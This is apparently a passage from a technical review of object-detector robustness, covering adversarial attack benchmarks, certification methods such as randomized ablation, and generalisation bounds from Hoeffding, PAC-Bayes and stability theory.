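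Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied errors on an artificial image task with almost unlimited training data. Errors on ordinary test images were mostly near the true boundary between the classes, where people also find the task hard. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attack to images that could occur in the task removed 90% of adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

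Resistance to chosen changes doesn't guarantee resistance to every natural change either. Ford and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks, and its accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast was 55%, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. They also describe a handwritten-digit network that became more resistant to small chosen changes but not to noise. Still, a random test can expose a bad defence. Several published defences that made harmful changes harder to find, without removing them, also failed to improve resistance to Gaussian noise.

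### Attacks on object detectors

Attackers may try to remove a detector's boxes, add false ones, move boxes or change their classes. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) compares four such attacks on seven detectors. All the detectors were trained on COCO, and the test photos came from PASCAL VOC.

The strongest attack was OSFD, which distorts the patterns inside a network that help it recognise objects. CAA mainly changes the classes that a detector assigns to objects, taking into account which objects usually appear together. The table shows the percentage of its mAP that each detector lost, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. An attack is built on a detector if it uses that detector's internal calculations to decide how to change the photo. Winter and colleagues built CAA on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN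 together.

| Detector | mAP without attack | OSFD built on YOLOv3 | OSFD built on Faster R-CNN | OSFD built on Mask R-CNN | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 91% | 70% | 67% | 92% |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 93% | 97% | 89% | 41% |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 91% | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| DETR | 80.3 | 90% | 93% | 90% | 55% |
| Mask R-CNN | 86.9 | 86% | 78% | 99% | 16% |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 84% | 70% | 76% | 11% |
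| DINO | 89.6 | 27% | 15% | 40% | 4% |

OSFD took 44 seconds per photo, and the version built on YOLOv3 changed no colour value by more than 7 on the scale from 0 to 255. Random changes of up to 8 lowered the accuracy of Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier by less than 5 points. OSFD did far more damage, although the model and task were different.

DINO, a transformer-based detector that is separate from the DINOv2 models, did best. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to it, and they write that its largest loss was 27%. But their table lists a loss of 40% from the attack built on Mask R-CNN. In this benchmark, Mask R-CNN has the same type of transformer backbone as DINO, which may be why that attack worked better. The benchmark included no attack built on DINO itself, so its lead doesn't show that it would resist an attacker who had a copy of it.

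A transformer-based detector can fail under a direct attack. The AFOG attack, built on DETR, reduced DETR's mAP from 80.3 to 13.2. But when Winter and colleagues resized the altered photos to their original dimensions, its mAP recovered to 66.6. Processing a photo before detection can therefore weaken chosen changes as well as random ones.

These attacks change the whole photo slightly, so they are not chosen masks. Winter and colleagues also describe Adversarial Semantic Contours, an attack that makes a detector miss objects by changing a small number of pixels around their outlines, which is closer to chosen masking. Zhou and colleagues came closer still when they searched for the most harmful black patches on seal photos.

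The best defence in the benchmark was adversarial training. YOLOv3 scored 6.6 against the OSFD attack built on it, but 69.1 after further training on photos altered by OSFD. Its score on ordinary photos fell by just 2.3 points, to 73.5. Training against one attack gave less protection from others. A version trained on a strong attack called EBAD, which changes the classes of objects, scored 49.4 against OSFD. Training on a mix of the two kinds of altered photo gave good results against both attacks. Winter and colleagues tested the retrained detectors with the same set of attacks, so a new attack designed to get around the training might do more damage.

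### Certificates for boxes

No number of failed attacks can prove that a detector is safe, because a better attack may succeed. A certificate proves that no attack can succeed using changes of a given kind and size.

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) describes IBP IoU, the method behind VerifIoU. Existing software first calculates, layer by layer, a range for every number the network computes that covers all the allowed changes to the photo. This gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the box's four edges. IBP IoU then finds the lowest IoU with the correct box that any combination of edges within these limits could have.

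The last step is easy because IoU always falls as an edge moves away from its correct position. The worst case therefore has every edge at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 combinations to check. Suppose the correct box is 100 × 100 pixels and each edge can be off by up to 5 pixels either way. The worst combination is a 90 × 90 box inside the correct one, so no allowed change can lower the IoU below 0.81.

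A simpler method bounds each part of the IoU formula separately. The overlap is at least 90 × 90 = 8,100 pixels, and the predicted box has at most 110 × 110 = 12,100. Combining these extremes gives an IoU of 8,100/(10,000 + 12,100 − 8,100), or 0.58. This bound is far too low because no real box has both the smallest overlap and the largest area.

The main limitation is that Cohen and colleagues tested the method on very small networks, which return a single box around an airport runway or a digit on a black background. The largest noise they considered was 0.002 per value, which is about half a level on the scale from 0 to 255 if the values run from 0 to 1.

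Masking would be much harder to cover. A mask can turn any pixel black, so each pixel's range would have to include its original colour and black. These ranges would also allow a photo in which every pixel is black, for which no useful guarantee is possible.

Other certificates require running the detector on many altered copies. Winter and colleagues mention a method that adds random noise to the copies and takes the median of the box coordinates, which gives a guarantee against changes of limited Euclidean length. ObjectSeeker protects against a patch, such as a printed sticker, whose position and appearance are unknown. It masks a different large area in each copy and combines the detections. If one area covers the whole patch, the patch can't affect the detections in that copy, and an object found in that copy remains in the combined list. This works because a patch is a single connected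 area. Ten harmful pixels scattered across a photo could remain outside the mask unless it covered almost the whole photo.

### A certificate from random masks

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) show how random masking can protect against changes to scattered pixels that an attacker has chosen. Their classifier makes many copies of an image, each keeping only a few random pixels. A network labels every copy, and the classifier returns the most common label.

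Suppose the image has $d$ pixels, each copy keeps $k$ of them and the attacker changes $\rho$ pixels in any way. If a copy keeps none of the changed pixels, it is identical to the copy that the original image would have produced, so its vote can't change. The share of copies with at least one changed pixel is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k} \bigg/ \binom{d}{k}.$$

The attacker can therefore change the vote share of any class by at most $\Delta$. If the winning class has a share of more than $0.5 + \Delta$, it keeps its majority whatever the attacker does.

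When each copy keeps 5% of the pixels, the share of copies that keep at least one of $\rho$ changed pixels is $\Delta \approx 1 - 0.95^{\rho}$. With ten changed pixels, $\Delta$ is 40%, so the winning class needs more than 90% of the votes. With 13, it needs 98.7%. With 14, $\Delta$ is 51%, and even a unanimous vote is not enough.

Another version of the certificate compares the winning class with the runner-up. For ten pixels, the winner must lead by more than 80 percentage points, so a share of 85% could be enough if the other votes are spread over many classes. The limit is still 13 pixels, because a lead can't exceed 100 points.

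The certificate requires far heavier masking than an ordinary stability test. The table gives the limits for different masking rates in a large photo.

| Pixels masked in each copy | Copies reached by ten changed pixels | Most changed pixels that a certificate can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | nearly 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0 |
| 90% | 65% | 6 |
| 95% | 40% | 13 |
| 99% | 10% | 68 |

At a masking rate of 1%, a single changed pixel appears in 99% of the copies. By this argument, even a perfect stability test result at that rate guarantees nothing about a change to one chosen pixel.

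There are too many possible copies to count every vote, so Levine and Feizi estimate the vote share from a random sample. Their certificates hold with 95% confidence. If all 100 copies in a sample agree, the true share could still be as low as 97%, which would be enough to certify 12 pixels but not 13.

Sutton and colleagues argue that certifying robustness by adding random noise is inefficient, since finding one harmful change can take exponentially many samples. That is a good objection to a test that looks for rare failures, but it doesn't apply to this certificate, which requires only an estimate of the vote share and gets the rest from the proof. However, the guarantee covers the result of the vote, not the network's label for the full photo.

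### What certificates cost

The vote is less accurate than an ordinary classifier because each copy contains so little of the image. Half of all test images are correctly classified and have a certificate for at least the number of pixels in the table's last column.

| Collection | Pixels kept | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Certified pixels (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
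| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 of 1,024 | 74.2% | 93.0% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.2% | 93.0% | 4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 |

Keeping about 5% of the pixels lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 19 points. Keeping three times as many recovers 11 of these points but reduces the median certificate from 7 pixels to 4. Part of the loss comes from poor generalisation. With 50 pixels kept, the network labelled 96.6% of masked training photos correctly but only 68.3% of masked test photos, although it had seen new random masks throughout training.

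The certified number of pixels can also be much lower than the number needed to fool the classifier. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi attacked the vote directly and had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with the certified 8. The smallest harmful change for a typical digit is probably between these figures. The same attack on an ordinary network required changing only 9 pixels.

The fill value matters less here than in a test of an ordinary detector, because the network trains on masked images. Levine and Feizi gave missing pixels a code that no real colour can have. Filling them with the mean colour instead lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only half a point and left the median certificate at 7 pixels. Lee and colleagues' method replaces the missing pixels with random colours. It did much worse, with a median certificate on ImageNet of 1 pixel, compared with 16 for Levine and Feizi's method.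 The network can't distinguish random colours from real pixels, so each copy gives it less information.

The other major drawback is computing time. An ordinary prediction needs one run of the network, but Levine and Feizi ran it on 1,000 copies of each photo to find the winning class and another 10,000 to estimate that class's share. At 14 milliseconds per copy, the speed of YOLOv3 in the D-RISE experiments, this would take about two and a half minutes per photo.

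Levine and Feizi tested only classifiers, but the same proof could cover a yes-or-no question about a detector, such as whether it finds a dog whose box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a given box. The detector's answer on each copy would count as one vote. But certifying an answer for a 640 × 640 photo against changes to 4,096 chosen pixels (about as many as a random mask covers at a rate of 1%) would limit each copy to 68 pixels, which is far too few for a detector to find a dog.

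## What probabilistic generalisation theory guarantees

Generalisation theory covers a model's average error on new photos, not its result on any particular one. If a model gets 5% of a random sample of photos wrong, its error rate on all photos from the same source is probably close to 5%. A certificate, by contrast, covers a single photo and every change to it up to a given size.

### One fixed model

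Petersen and Zech distinguish a model's risk, its average loss over the data distribution, from its empirical risk, its average loss on a sample. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk $R$ is the true error rate and the empirical risk $\hat R$ is the share of $m$ test photos that the model gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart $R$ and $\hat R$ are likely to be.

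To derive it, let $X_i$ be 1 if the model is wrong on photo $i$ and 0 otherwise. If $\hat R$ exceeds $R$ by at least $\varepsilon$, then for any $s>0$ the quantity $e^{s\sum_i (X_i-R)}$ is at least $e^{sm\varepsilon}$. The probability that a positive quantity reaches a given value is at most its mean divided by that value, so

$$\Pr[\hat R - R \ge \varepsilon] \le e^{-sm\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i e^{s(X_i-R)}\Big].$$

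Because the photos are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means. Each of these is at most $e^{s^2/8}$, since $X_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is then at most $e^{ms^2/8-sm\varepsilon}$, which is smallest at $s=4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. The same argument covers the case where $\hat R$ is too low, so

$$\Pr\big[|\hat R-R|\ge\varepsilon\big]\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

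Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$, the accepted chance of being wrong, gives a margin of

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For 5,000 test photos and 95% confidence, the margin is $\sqrt{3.69/10{,}000}$, or about 1.9 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so the margin is the same for the smallest and largest YOLO26 models.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose when errors are rare because it must also hold for error rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses an exact alternative for yes-or-no outcomes. It finds the highest true error rate at which the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed is at least $\delta$. For 250 errors in 5,000 photos, the exact upper limit is 5.5% with 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), compared with 6.7% from the one-sided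 Hoeffding inequality.

Neither method applies directly to mAP, because mAP is computed by ranking the boxes from all the photos together, not by averaging a separate score for each photo. Suppose a detector finds the only cup in one photo with a confidence of 0.6, which gives an AP of 1 for cups. A second photo contains no cups, but the detector reports one with a confidence of 0.9. This false alarm ranks above the correct box and lowers the AP over both photos to 0.5.

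A tester can apply Hoeffding's inequality to any score between 0 and 1 computed from a single photo, such as the share of the photo's labelled objects that the detector misses. The sample size is the number of photos, not the number of objects, because objects in the same photo aren't independent.

### Choosing from many models

The bound for one model fails if the tester chooses the model using the test photos. Suppose 1,000 classifiers label photos "cat" or "dog" by coin toss. On 20 test photos, there is a 72% chance that at least one classifier gets 17 or more right. That classifier's true error rate is 50%, but anyone who picks it for its score will think the rate is at most 15%.

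The standard correction is to require the margin to hold for every candidate at once. The chance that it fails for at least one of $N$ models is at most the sum of the $N$ separate chances. Each model therefore gets only $\delta/N$ of the accepted risk, and the margin becomes

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For 5,000 photos, choosing from 100 models widens the margin from 1.9 to 2.9 points, and choosing from a million widens it to 4.2.

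Training also chooses a model by its score, but the candidates are all the networks with a given design, and the photos are the training set. If the margin $\varepsilon$ holds for every candidate, the one with the fewest training errors has a true error rate within $2\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's. This is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, where "probably" means with probability at least $1-\delta$ and "approximately correct" means within a stated error.

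*Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) defines two versions of PAC learning. In the realisable version, some model labels everything correctly, and the learner must find a model with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. In the agnostic version, there may be no perfect model, and the learner must find one whose error rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best model's. Object detection is closer to the agnostic version, because even the people who draw the boxes disagree about some of them. Hopkins and colleagues prove that any set of models that is learnable in the realisable version is also learnable in the agnostic one, although their method can take too much computing time to be practical.

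### Why the classical bounds fail for large networks

The smallest YOLO26 has 2.4 million parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, there are $2^{76{,}800{,}000}$ possible networks, and $\ln N$ is about 53 million. With COCO's 118,000 training photos, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{53{,}000{,}000}{236{,}000}}\approx 15,$$

or 1,500 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound is true but useless, or "vacuous". To get the margin down to 5 points, a description of the trained network would have to fit into about 106 bytes.

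Counting networks is crude because many of them give the same answers. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. For example, if each candidate labels numbers "yes" inside one interval and "no" outside it, the dimension is 2. Three numbers are too many because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. Petersen and Zech show that the VC bound is only useful if there are many more training examples than the dimension. For the usual kind of network, the dimension can grow slightly faster than the number of parameters. The well-known image classifiers they list all have more parameters than the 1.2 million photos they were trained on, and the largest has about 1,000 times as many.

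These bounds are limited because they have to cover every candidate, including those that merely memorise. Hopkins and colleagues give an example by Benedek and Itai in which the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each candidate labels either every number "yes" or only the numbers on a finite list. If the right answer is always "yes", a candidate that lists exactly the training numbers makes no training errors but is wrong on practically every new number, however large the training set. A bound that covers every candidate is therefore impossible. Learning is still easy, because after a single example the learner can answer "always yes" if its label is "yes" and "always no" if it isn't.

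Large networks can memorise their training data, even when the labels are random. A useful bound must therefore take into account which network training finds. One way to do this is to measure the size of the network's weights, but the resulting bounds can be far too loose to be useful. In tests by Bazinet and colleagues, one such bound limited the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier to about 300 million percent, and that of a CIFAR-10 classifier to about $4\times10^{21}$ percent. The true test errors were 0.5% and 5.8%.

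### What PAC-Bayes has achieved

PAC-Bayes theory charges each network according to how plausible it seemed before training. The analyst fixes a probability distribution $P$ over networks, the prior, without looking at the data used for the bound. Training then produces another distribution, $Q$, and each prediction comes from a network drawn at random from $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

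$$\text{average true error} \le \text{average training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. If $P$ treats $N$ networks equally and $Q$ always picks the same one, it equals $\ln N$, as in the bound for $N$ candidates. A better prior or a broader $Q$ makes it smaller. With 60,000 training images and 95% confidence, a divergence of 5,000 adds 20 points to the error and a divergence of 100 adds 3.

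A broad $Q$ only helps if the network still works when noise alters its weights. PAC-Bayes bounds therefore depend on stability to changes in the weights, not the pixels, although Xu and Mannor have derived a different bound from stability to changed inputs. Requiring stability to weight noise can reduce accuracy. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a little noise to the weights of a ResNet-18, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 67%. When they classified the same photos by comparing the network's last-hidden-layer activations with those of labelled photos, accuracy was still 84%.

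The table shows how much bounds for image classifiers have improved. The PAC-Bayes results are by Dziugaite and Roy (2017) and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021), and the compression result is by Lotfi and colleagues, all as listed by Göring and colleagues. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Images | Method | Test error | Guaranteed maximum | Guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
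| MNIST | PAC-Bayes, 2017 | 2.5% | 17% | network with random weights |
| MNIST | PAC-Bayes, 2021 | 1.4% | 2.3% | network with random weights |
| MNIST | Nearest neighbours, 2026 | 0.6% | 2.6% | ordinary network |
| CIFAR-10 | Compression, 2022 | not given | 58.2% | compressed network |
| CIFAR-10 | PAC-Bayes and a stand-in, 2026 | 5.8% | 28.1% | ordinary network |
| CIFAR-10 | Random subset and a stand-in, 2026 | 5.8% | 17.4% | ordinary network |
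| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours, 2026 | 4.3% | 12.4% | ordinary network |
| CIFAR-100 | Nearest neighbours, 2026 | 19.4% | 44.6% | ordinary network |

The two stand-in results are by Bazinet and colleagues. They train a second network, the stand-in, that is easier to certify, and measure how often the two networks disagree. The ordinary network can only be wrong where the stand-in is wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the sum of these two rates. Measuring disagreement requires new photos but no labels. On CIFAR-10, the PAC-Bayes stand-in had a guaranteed maximum error of 14.0%, and allowing for disagreement gave a maximum of 28.1% for the ordinary network.

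Göring and colleagues' own nearest-neighbour bound adds three rates. The first is the error rate of a classifier that gives each photo the most common label among the labelled photos most similar to it, as judged by the network's last hidden layer. The second is how often this classifier disagrees with the network, and the third is how often the network changes its answer when a fifth of the training data is left out. For the best CIFAR-10 network, the measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Most of the remaining 3.7 points in the bound are an allowance for sampling error.

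The tightest CIFAR-10 bounds in the table rely on labelled images that the network didn't train on, so they work much like ordinary tests. Testing a network directly still gives a tighter bound. If a fixed network gets 5.8% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images wrong, the exact method puts an upper bound of 6.4% on its true error rate with 99% confidence, the level Bazinet and colleagues use. Bounds based on training data are therefore more useful for studying why networks generalise, or for saving labelled data, than for certifying a detector that someone can test directly.

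Progress on larger models is more modest. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports loss bounds for two language models, both better than the loss from random guessing. For Gemma-2B, which has two billion parameters, the bound is 13.6 bits, compared with 18.0 bits for guessing.

### What an average guarantee leaves out

Even a perfectly tight bound on the average error does not guarantee a correct result on any particular photo. A detector with a 5% error rate could fail on every photo taken at night, if these make up 5% of the total. *Stability Analysis of a Neural Network*, an undated draft about detecting people, similarly distinguishes between knowing a model's total error with a stated probability and knowing its output on other images.

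Petersen and Zech use an example about coffee to explain why rare cases add so little to the expected error. Someone who never buys coffee for less than €1 can't learn to predict the quality of coffee at that price, but this hardly matters as long as they keep avoiding it, and the guarantee depends on their doing so. Similarly, a detector tested on the photos of someone who only takes pictures by day could have a low error rate and an excellent bound, but neither would apply once that person started taking pictures at night.

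Using the nearest-neighbour method with DINOv2, Göring and colleagues guaranteed an error rate of at most 23.1% on ImageNet. That guarantee did not cover ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, where the measured error was 37.5%. Some of the increase may come from having fewer labelled photos to compare with. They could guarantee a maximum of 43.0% on ImageNet-V2 only because they had labelled photos from it. They attribute the wider margin between measured and guaranteed error, 5.5 points instead of 2.2, to the harder setting, but their formula gives 5.5 points at this error rate for any set of 2,000 test photos, which is a fifth of ImageNet-V2.

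The test photos must also be independent of one another, and Petersen and Zech note that in practice they usually aren't. Suppose 5,000 phone photos consist of 500 bursts of ten nearly identical shots. The sample then contains little more information than 500 separate photos, for which the margin is 6.1 points instead of 1.9.

The guarantee also doesn't cover perturbed photos, since the source hardly ever produces them. For example, the classifier that Song and colleagues built from PixelDefend's parts is highly accurate on clean photos but gets most slightly noisy ones wrong. Hoeffding's inequality would still correctly confirm its accuracy on clean photos. Göring and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't certify robustness. A tester could extend the bound to masked photos by applying a new random mask to each labelled test photo. The bound would then cover the average error at the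 masking rate and fill value used, but still not the error on any particular photo.

### Right on average and right every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much inconsistency an average score can hide, using language models instead of detectors. Their test has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four close variants, which differ in things such as names, word order or picture layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

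The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but the chance of getting all 16 tries right averaged 86%. An average of 97% alone doesn't determine this figure. If every error fell in a few families that a model always got wrong, the chance would also be 97%. If errors were independent, it would be $0.97^{16}$, or 61%. If they were spread as widely as possible, with at most one in any set of 16, it would be 52%.

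Models with similar average scores can also differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single tries and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, a gap of 6.6 points. When 16 right answers were required, they scored 63.0% and 92.4%, a gap of 29.4 points. About 4 points of the larger gap came from Claude's refusals to answer, which counted as failures.

These scores don't measure how often the models fail on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong. The variants are also larger changes than a random mask at a low rate, and some change the correct answer. But the same arithmetic applies to a detector, so a low average error on single photos doesn't show whether it would find the same bicycle in all of ten nearly identical ones.

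### Drawing masks instead of photos

A masking test can provide a guarantee for one photo, because it samples something else.

| | Sampling photos | Sampling masks for one photo |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | average error rate | this photo's stability rate |
| Labels needed | yes | no |
| Basis for independence | an assumption about how people take photos | the tester's random numbers |
| Not covered | this photo, other sources, perturbed photos | correctness, other photos, other kinds of change |

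With the photo, the detector and the settings fixed, let $Z_i$ be 1 if the boxes meet the stability criterion under mask $i$ and 0 otherwise. Since the tester draws every mask separately in the same way, the $Z_i$ are independent and all have the same mean, the true stability rate $S(x)$. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the estimate $\hat S(x)$ from $N$ masks:

$$|\hat S(x)-S(x)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\quad\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

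The guarantee holds for any photo, as long as the tester chooses it before drawing the masks. The photo can differ from the training data, come from an unusual phone or be picked by someone who hopes the detector will fail.

The margin is 13.6 points for 100 masks, 4.3 for 1,000 and 1.9 for 5,000. Bazinet and colleagues use an exact method for disagreement between two networks. The same method works for disagreement between the outputs on the original and masked photos, and it gives a tighter limit when failures are rare.

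Choosing photos after seeing the results brings back the problem of the coin-tossing classifiers. A developer who tests 1,000 photos and displays the most stable ones needs a margin that holds for all 1,000 at once. That margin is 23 points with 100 masks per photo and 7.3 points with 1,000 masks per photo. The correction works even if all the photos share the same masks, because it adds up the chances of failure for each photo, which doesn't require the failures to be independent.

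A bound on the stability rate, however tight, doesn't show that the boxes are right. Labelled photos can provide that evidence if the question has one right answer that masking doesn't change, such as whether a photo contains a dog. Suppose a model gets 250 of 5,000 labelled photos wrong. On another 5,000 photos without labels, each given one random mask, masking changes its answer on 100. The exact upper limits are 5.6% for the error rate and 2.4% for the rate of change, each with 97.5% confidence. As with the stand-in networks, the error rate on masked photos is at most the sum of the two, about 8%, with 95% confidence. This is again an average over photos, so it only applies to new photos from the same source.

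## Theorems that derive generalisation from stability

If small changes have little effect on a model, its training score can't depend much on quirks of particular photos. Theorems based on this idea bound the generalisation gap. Depending on the theorem, the changes are to the training data, the network's weights, or the photo given to the trained network. A masking test changes only the photo, so it is relevant to fewer of these theorems than the word "stability" suggests.

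### Changing the training data or the weights

Algorithmic stability is a property of a training procedure, not of a finished model. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define its strongest form, uniform stability. Let $A_S$ be the model that training produces from a set $S$ of $n$ labelled photos, and $A_{S\setminus i}$ the model it produces without photo $i$. The procedure has uniform stability $\beta$ if, for every training set $S$, every $i$ and every labelled photo $z$,

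$$|\ell(A_S,z)-\ell(A_{S\setminus i},z)|\le\beta,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. Replacing a photo means removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most $2\beta$. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R\le\hat R+2\beta+(4n\beta+M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term $2\beta$ bounds the average gap, which equals the average difference between the loss on a photo outside the training set and the loss on the same photo after it replaces one of the training photos. The last term allows for training sets whose gap is larger than average. Replacing one photo changes the gap by at most $4\beta+M/n$, so McDiarmid's inequality, which generalises Hoeffding's, bounds how far the gap is likely to be from its average.

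With COCO's 118,000 training photos, a loss between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.8 percentage points if $\beta$ is $1/n$. But if $\beta$ is 0.001, the margin is 169 points, which makes the bound vacuous.

Later work has greatly reduced this sensitivity to $\beta$. Feldman and Vondrak (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, pointed out that the 2002 bound is vacuous when the stability is $1/\sqrt n$ (about 0.003 for COCO) or worse. They replaced the factor $\sqrt n$ with logarithms, and Bousquet and Klochkov (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, gave a shorter proof of a stronger result. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, removed the last factor of $\ln n$ and proved that the resulting bound is optimal in the worst case, up to constant factors.

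The table compares the part of each bound that depends on stability, leaving out constant factors. It assumes that replacing one of COCO's photos changes any loss by at most $\gamma=0.001$.

| Bound | Stability term | Value in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | $\gamma\sqrt{n\ln(1/\delta)}$ | 59 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | $\sqrt{\gamma\ln(1/\delta)}$ | 5.5 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2019 | $\gamma\ln n\,\ln(n/\delta)$ | 17 |
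| Bousquet and Klochkov, 2019 | $\gamma\ln n\,\ln(1/\delta)$ | 3.5 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | $\gamma\ln(1/\delta)$ | 0.3 |

At this value of $\gamma$, the second Feldman and Vondrak bound is worse than the first. It is better only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.0001.

None of these improvements helps if $\gamma$ is close to 1, as it may well be for a large network. A network that has memorised a mislabelled photo gives the wrong label it was trained on when that photo is in the training set and probably a different label when it isn't, so its loss on that photo changes by almost 1. Uniform stability depends on the worst photo, so one such photo is enough to bring $\gamma$ close to 1. If the loss can only be 0 or 1, $\beta$ must also be 0 or 1, so the theory is more useful for losses computed from continuous scores.

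Training a detector also involves chance, such as the order in which it processes the photos. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen extend their result to random training procedures, whose outcome only needs to be stable on average over the random choices. They also bound the difference between the slopes of the training loss and the true loss, improving a 2025 result by Zhu and colleagues. This matters for neural networks because training often ends where the slope is nearly zero without reaching the lowest possible loss. However, a small slope on new data doesn't mean the error is low.

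A masking test can't measure $\beta$ or $\gamma$, because it doesn't involve retraining the detector. A tester would have to leave out photos, train again and compare the results, as Göring and colleagues did when they left out a fifth of the training data. Even that would give only a lower bound on $\beta$, because $\beta$ covers every possible training set and photo.

Masking the training photos would be yet another experiment. In *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Wang and Ban (2024) study how a network's trained weights move when the training images change slightly and their labels stay the same. Many sets of weights can fit the same data equally well, so they follow the whole set of solutions near the original one. For fully connected networks, they prove under certain assumptions that this set moves by at most a constant times the change in the images.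 They also estimate the new weights of a ResNet-56 without retraining it. Their bound on the change in weights doesn't bound the error on new photos.

Work on flat minima also studies stability to changes in the weights, on which PAC-Bayes bounds depend. A flat minimum is a trained network whose loss barely rises when small random noise alters its weights. Suppose the prior $P$ adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the starting weights, and $Q$ adds the same noise to the trained weights. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is then the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by $2\sigma^2$. If the distance is 10, a network that tolerates noise of 0.1 has a divergence of 5,000, which added 20 points to the bound in the earlier example. A network that tolerates noise of 0.5 has a divergence of 200, which would add only 4. However, networks that give identical outputs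 can differ in flatness. With the common ReLU activation function, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves every output the same but changes how much a given amount of noise raises the loss. A masking test doesn't measure flatness. A YOLO detector applies the same weights at every position, so no change to them reproduces a mask, whereas in a fully connected first layer, blackening a pixel has the same effect as setting that pixel's weights to zero.

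### Dividing the possible photos into cells

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, consider changes to the input. They divide all possible labelled photos into $K$ cells, without looking at the training set. A training procedure is $(K,\varepsilon)$-robust if the loss on any training photo differs by at most $\varepsilon$ from the loss on any other photo in the same cell. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the generalisation gap then satisfies

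$$|R-\hat R|\le\varepsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

To prove this, let $p_k$ be the probability that a new photo falls in cell $k$, $n_k$ the number of training photos in that cell, and $a_k$ the model's average loss on new photos there. The true average loss is $\sum_k p_k a_k$. Now replace each probability with the share of training photos in the cell, which gives $\sum_k (n_k/n)\,a_k$. This differs from the training loss by at most $\varepsilon$, because each training photo's loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss on every other photo in its cell. It differs from the true loss by at most

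$$M\sum_k\left|p_k-\frac{n_k}{n}\right|.$$

The last step is to show that this sum is small. The sum is twice the largest amount by which the share of training photos in any group of cells exceeds that group's probability. There are $2^K$ possible groups, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each, so the probability that the sum reaches $\lambda$ is at most $2^K e^{-n\lambda^2/2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives the square root in the theorem.

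The number of cells makes this bound hard to use for photos. With 118,000 training photos and a loss between 0 and 1, the second term is below 1 only if $K$ is less than about 85,000. Reducing the term to 0.05 would require $K$ to be at most 208. But a 640 × 640 photo has 1,228,800 colour values, and splitting each into a dark half and a bright half creates $2^{1{,}228{,}800}$ cells. A limit of 85,000 cells would allow only 16 of the values to be split.

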